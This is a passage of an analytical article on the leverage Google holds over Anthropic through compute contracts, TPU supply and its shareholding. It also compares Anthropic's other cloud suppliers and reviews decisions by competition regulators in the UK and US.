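Google's contracts give it some power over Anthropic that its shares do not. Zinner makes this point about Anthropic's suppliers in general, and adds that having contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Google has the right to defer some of its later funding. Threatening to do so would have been useful in the spring, but it gives Google little leverage now that Anthropic has well over $100 billion in cash and only $10 billion of Google's facility remains.

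Late delivery of computing capacity could do more damage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Google openly gives DeepMind priority access to its chips. If Google delivers late, Anthropic can't simply move its minimum spending to Amazon.

If Google delivered half of the average annual minimum six months late, Anthropic would be short about $4 billion of computing. At $55 of computing for every $100 of revenue, the delay could hold back more than $7 billion of sales unless Anthropic found replacement capacity. The delay would also hurt Google, which earns nothing on capacity it hasn't delivered.

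Google might also be able to raise prices. Anthropic's minimum purchase is a sum of money, so it would buy less computing if chip prices rose. Long contracts usually fix prices or set a formula for them, but Anthropic has not disclosed the pricing terms of its contract.

As a reseller, Google could feature Gemini more prominently than Claude, pay its salespeople more to sell Gemini, or charge Anthropic a higher fee. The fees are already large. Anthropic's payments to its cloud sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. If nearly all of that went to the cloud marketplaces, the average fee was at least about 35% of what Anthropic sold through them. Customers could respond to a worse deal by buying Claude directly or from another cloud company.

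Google's guarantee of the Kentucky data-centre lease is the clearest known case of a contract that affects Anthropic's choice of chips. The guarantee is strongest while the site mainly uses TPUs. But it covers only one site, and it matters most to the landlord's lenders.

Google also has a strong reason not to sabotage Anthropic. If obstruction took 10% off Anthropic's share price, Google would lose about $20 billion on its stake, more than Anthropic's average minimum annual payment. It would also discourage other AI companies from renting TPUs. Ordinary favouritism is a more realistic risk. In a shortage, Google could give Gemini the newest chips and Anthropic the later deliveries, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had treated Anthropic unfairly.

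### Claude on a rival's machines

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied Claude's weights could run the model without paying to train it. Anthropic has to put the weights on every machine that serves Claude, including those in Google's data centres.

Encryption protects the weights in storage and as they move across a network. Protecting them in use is harder because the chip has to work with the unencrypted numbers. Cloud companies can keep data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the machine, and let the customer check which software is running there. But Google designs the TPU and much of the software around it, so Anthropic has to trust Google for part of the protection.

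Anthropic also restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it, which gives Anthropic time to notice. The limit works better against an outside hacker than against a company that runs the building and the network.

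Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that a model's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. He thought Anthropic was probably not secure against corporate espionage by its cloud providers. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the same security standard in cloud environments as elsewhere. Outsiders can't check either view without knowing what access Google's staff have.

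No public evidence suggests that Google has taken Claude's weights or used Anthropic's data to improve Gemini. Stealing either would expose Google to a huge lawsuit and could ruin its cloud business, which depends on companies trusting it with their secrets. Google could more easily learn things it doesn't have to steal, such as how quickly Anthropic's demand is growing and how large a cluster it wants for its next model. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that cloud providers may gain insights that help their competing efforts.

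### Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Anthropic has limited Google's influence mainly by signing large contracts with other companies.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | End date | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
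| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same, but it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Google Cloud's minimum is about 14% of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Rijo reports. Adding the roughly $161.2 billion that Anthropic owes for the TPU equipment it leases from Broadcom brings the share to almost a third. With the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 and the other spending that Anthropic expects but left out of the total, the share is about 40%.

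The Broadcom lease makes Anthropic less dependent on Google from day to day, because Google doesn't run those machines. Anthropic still needs Google to fix bugs in the chip's software and design future versions of the chip.

Amazon's position is much like Google's. It bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an April agreement and promised more money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reached computing capacity milestones. Anthropic has to spend an average of $11 billion a year with Amazon, compared with $16.5 billion with Google.

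Amazon could own a much larger share of Anthropic than Google does. From its early investments, it still holds notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). If Amazon converted all of them, it would own 23.6% of the company, by Lichtenberg's figures from the final prospectus. Those shares wouldn't carry votes either.

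The notes also make Amazon a creditor, which Google currently is not. If Anthropic doesn't repay a note by its due date, Amazon can deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon is unlikely to need this right while each share is worth more than twenty times the conversion price.

Microsoft's contract is smaller and gives Anthropic slightly more protection against late delivery. Microsoft also sells Claude and owns shares in Anthropic, but it has a large stake in OpenAI, so Anthropic can't rely on it as a neutral alternative.

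Anthropic's largest monthly bill will soon be for computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, which makes a competing model called Grok. At $3.1 billion a month, the payments would come to about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's average minimum annual payments to Google and Amazon combined. SpaceXAI could stop supplying this capacity in the spring of 2027. In this respect, SpaceXAI poses a greater risk to Anthropic than Google does, because Google has a long contract and a stake in Anthropic's success.

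### How quickly Anthropic could move its work

Anthropic already serves Claude on three kinds of chips and can send requests to whichever kind has spare capacity, so it can move some work between them quickly. If Google's machines failed for an afternoon, Anthropic could presumably shift much of the load within hours, provided it had spare chips elsewhere.

The chips do not behave identically, though. In September 2025 Anthropic publicly described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One came from a bug in the software that translates programs for TPUs. The bug sometimes made the model skip the most likely next token. Anthropic's engineers have to test each new model on each kind of chip for problems like this.

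Training is harder to move. Engineers divide a large model among thousands of chips to suit each chip's memory and the connections between them. Moving an unfinished training run from TPUs to GPUs would mean dividing the model differently, rewriting the slowest parts of the program and checking that the model still learns as expected. This would probably take weeks or months for a company that already knows both chips. Anthropic would do better to finish the run and start the next one elsewhere.

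In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a June note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceXAI would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. Anthropic was then due to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month, less than half the later monthly figure, so a move in 2027 could cost considerably more. Leaving Google might be harder still, because many companies offer the Nvidia chips that SpaceXAI provides.

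The shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle to replacing Google than the software. Anthropic spent more on short-term computing in the third quarter than its average quarterly minimum with Google, so it could probably replace a good part of Google Cloud's capacity within a few months, at a high price. Replacing all its TPUs would take years, because most suppliers have already promised their chips and power to other customers.

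### What competition authorities have decided

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Google's partnership with Anthropic had given Google "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. On 19 November it decided that the partnership had not, and closed the case. It did not have to decide whether the partnership was good or bad for competition, because without material influence there was no merger to investigate.

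That decision is less relevant to Google's position today. Google's investment in Anthropic has grown from about $3 billion in early 2025 to $33.3 billion now, and Anthropic has since promised to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. The CMA can consider commercial dependence as well as shares. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, though it saw no later change of control that it could investigate.

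The CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined market share was too small. The turnover threshold is now £100 million, but Anthropic almost certainly exceeds it, so its turnover would no longer prevent a review.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked more broadly at partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. In January 2024 the FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about theirs. A year later the FTC (2025) published a staff report, which did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Staff worried that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it harder for AI labs to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information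 that competitors couldn't get.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the last two worries were reasonable. Anthropic has signed minimum-spend commitments that last into the 2030s and says its suppliers can see some of its prices, but neither fact proves that competition has suffered.

The US Justice Department came closest to making Google give up its stake in Anthropic. After a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department worried that Google could use these stakes to control a technology that might replace search. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would hurt the company and help larger competitors.

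The department dropped the proposal in March 2025. It said evidence from AI companies had shown that a ban could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The judge's September 2025 decision on remedies did not change Google's stake in Anthropic.

No competition authority is known to have challenged the April 2026 deal by early December. US law may have made it easier for the deal to avoid review, because companies generally have to notify the government before buying large amounts of voting shares, but not before buying non-voting shares.

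The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in September, but it is separate from the matter of Google's stake. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, described it as a consumer-protection case. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company filed its prospectus.

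Khan, who has left the FTC, told Axios in November that the stakes held by Amazon and Google create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. In December, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) raised a broader concern about what such concentrated corporate power means for workers and retirement savings.

### Does the money help or harm competition?

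Owning part of a competitor can make a company compete less hard, even if its stake carries no votes. When Google loses a customer to Claude, it gets some of the money back through its stake in Anthropic, so it has less reason to cut Gemini's price to keep that customer.

Google's shares are only a small part of this effect, so a regulator who looked only at them would miss most of what Google gets back. If a business moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude on Google Cloud, Google keeps about $40 from a 35% fee and its profit on $15 of TPU rent, compared with about $90 from Gemini. Anthropic is left with $50, and Google's 13.4% share of that is less than $7, even before Anthropic pays for research.

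The main reason for concern is therefore the supply of computing capacity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft control much of the world's capacity, and all three sell models of their own. A new AI lab that wants to train a frontier model will probably need one of them, and may have to accept a long contract and give up shares. Anthropic could bargain with all three because each wanted Claude, but a less successful lab might get worse terms.

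But Google's money and chips have helped keep a strong independent company in the market. Anthropic sells Claude through all three big cloud providers, and businesses can choose between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models. If the Justice Department had forced Google to sell its Anthropic shares in 2025, Anthropic might have struggled to raise money while so many existing shares were for sale.

That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic has since raised about $90 billion from the public and no longer needs Google as an investor. A gradual sale of Google's stake would probably do Anthropic little harm, but it would do little to reduce Google's influence, because Anthropic would still need just as many TPUs. A regulator concerned about this could let Google keep the shares and instead require it to deliver chips on fair terms, keep Anthropic's information away from the Gemini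 team, and stop tying its guarantees to the use of TPUs.
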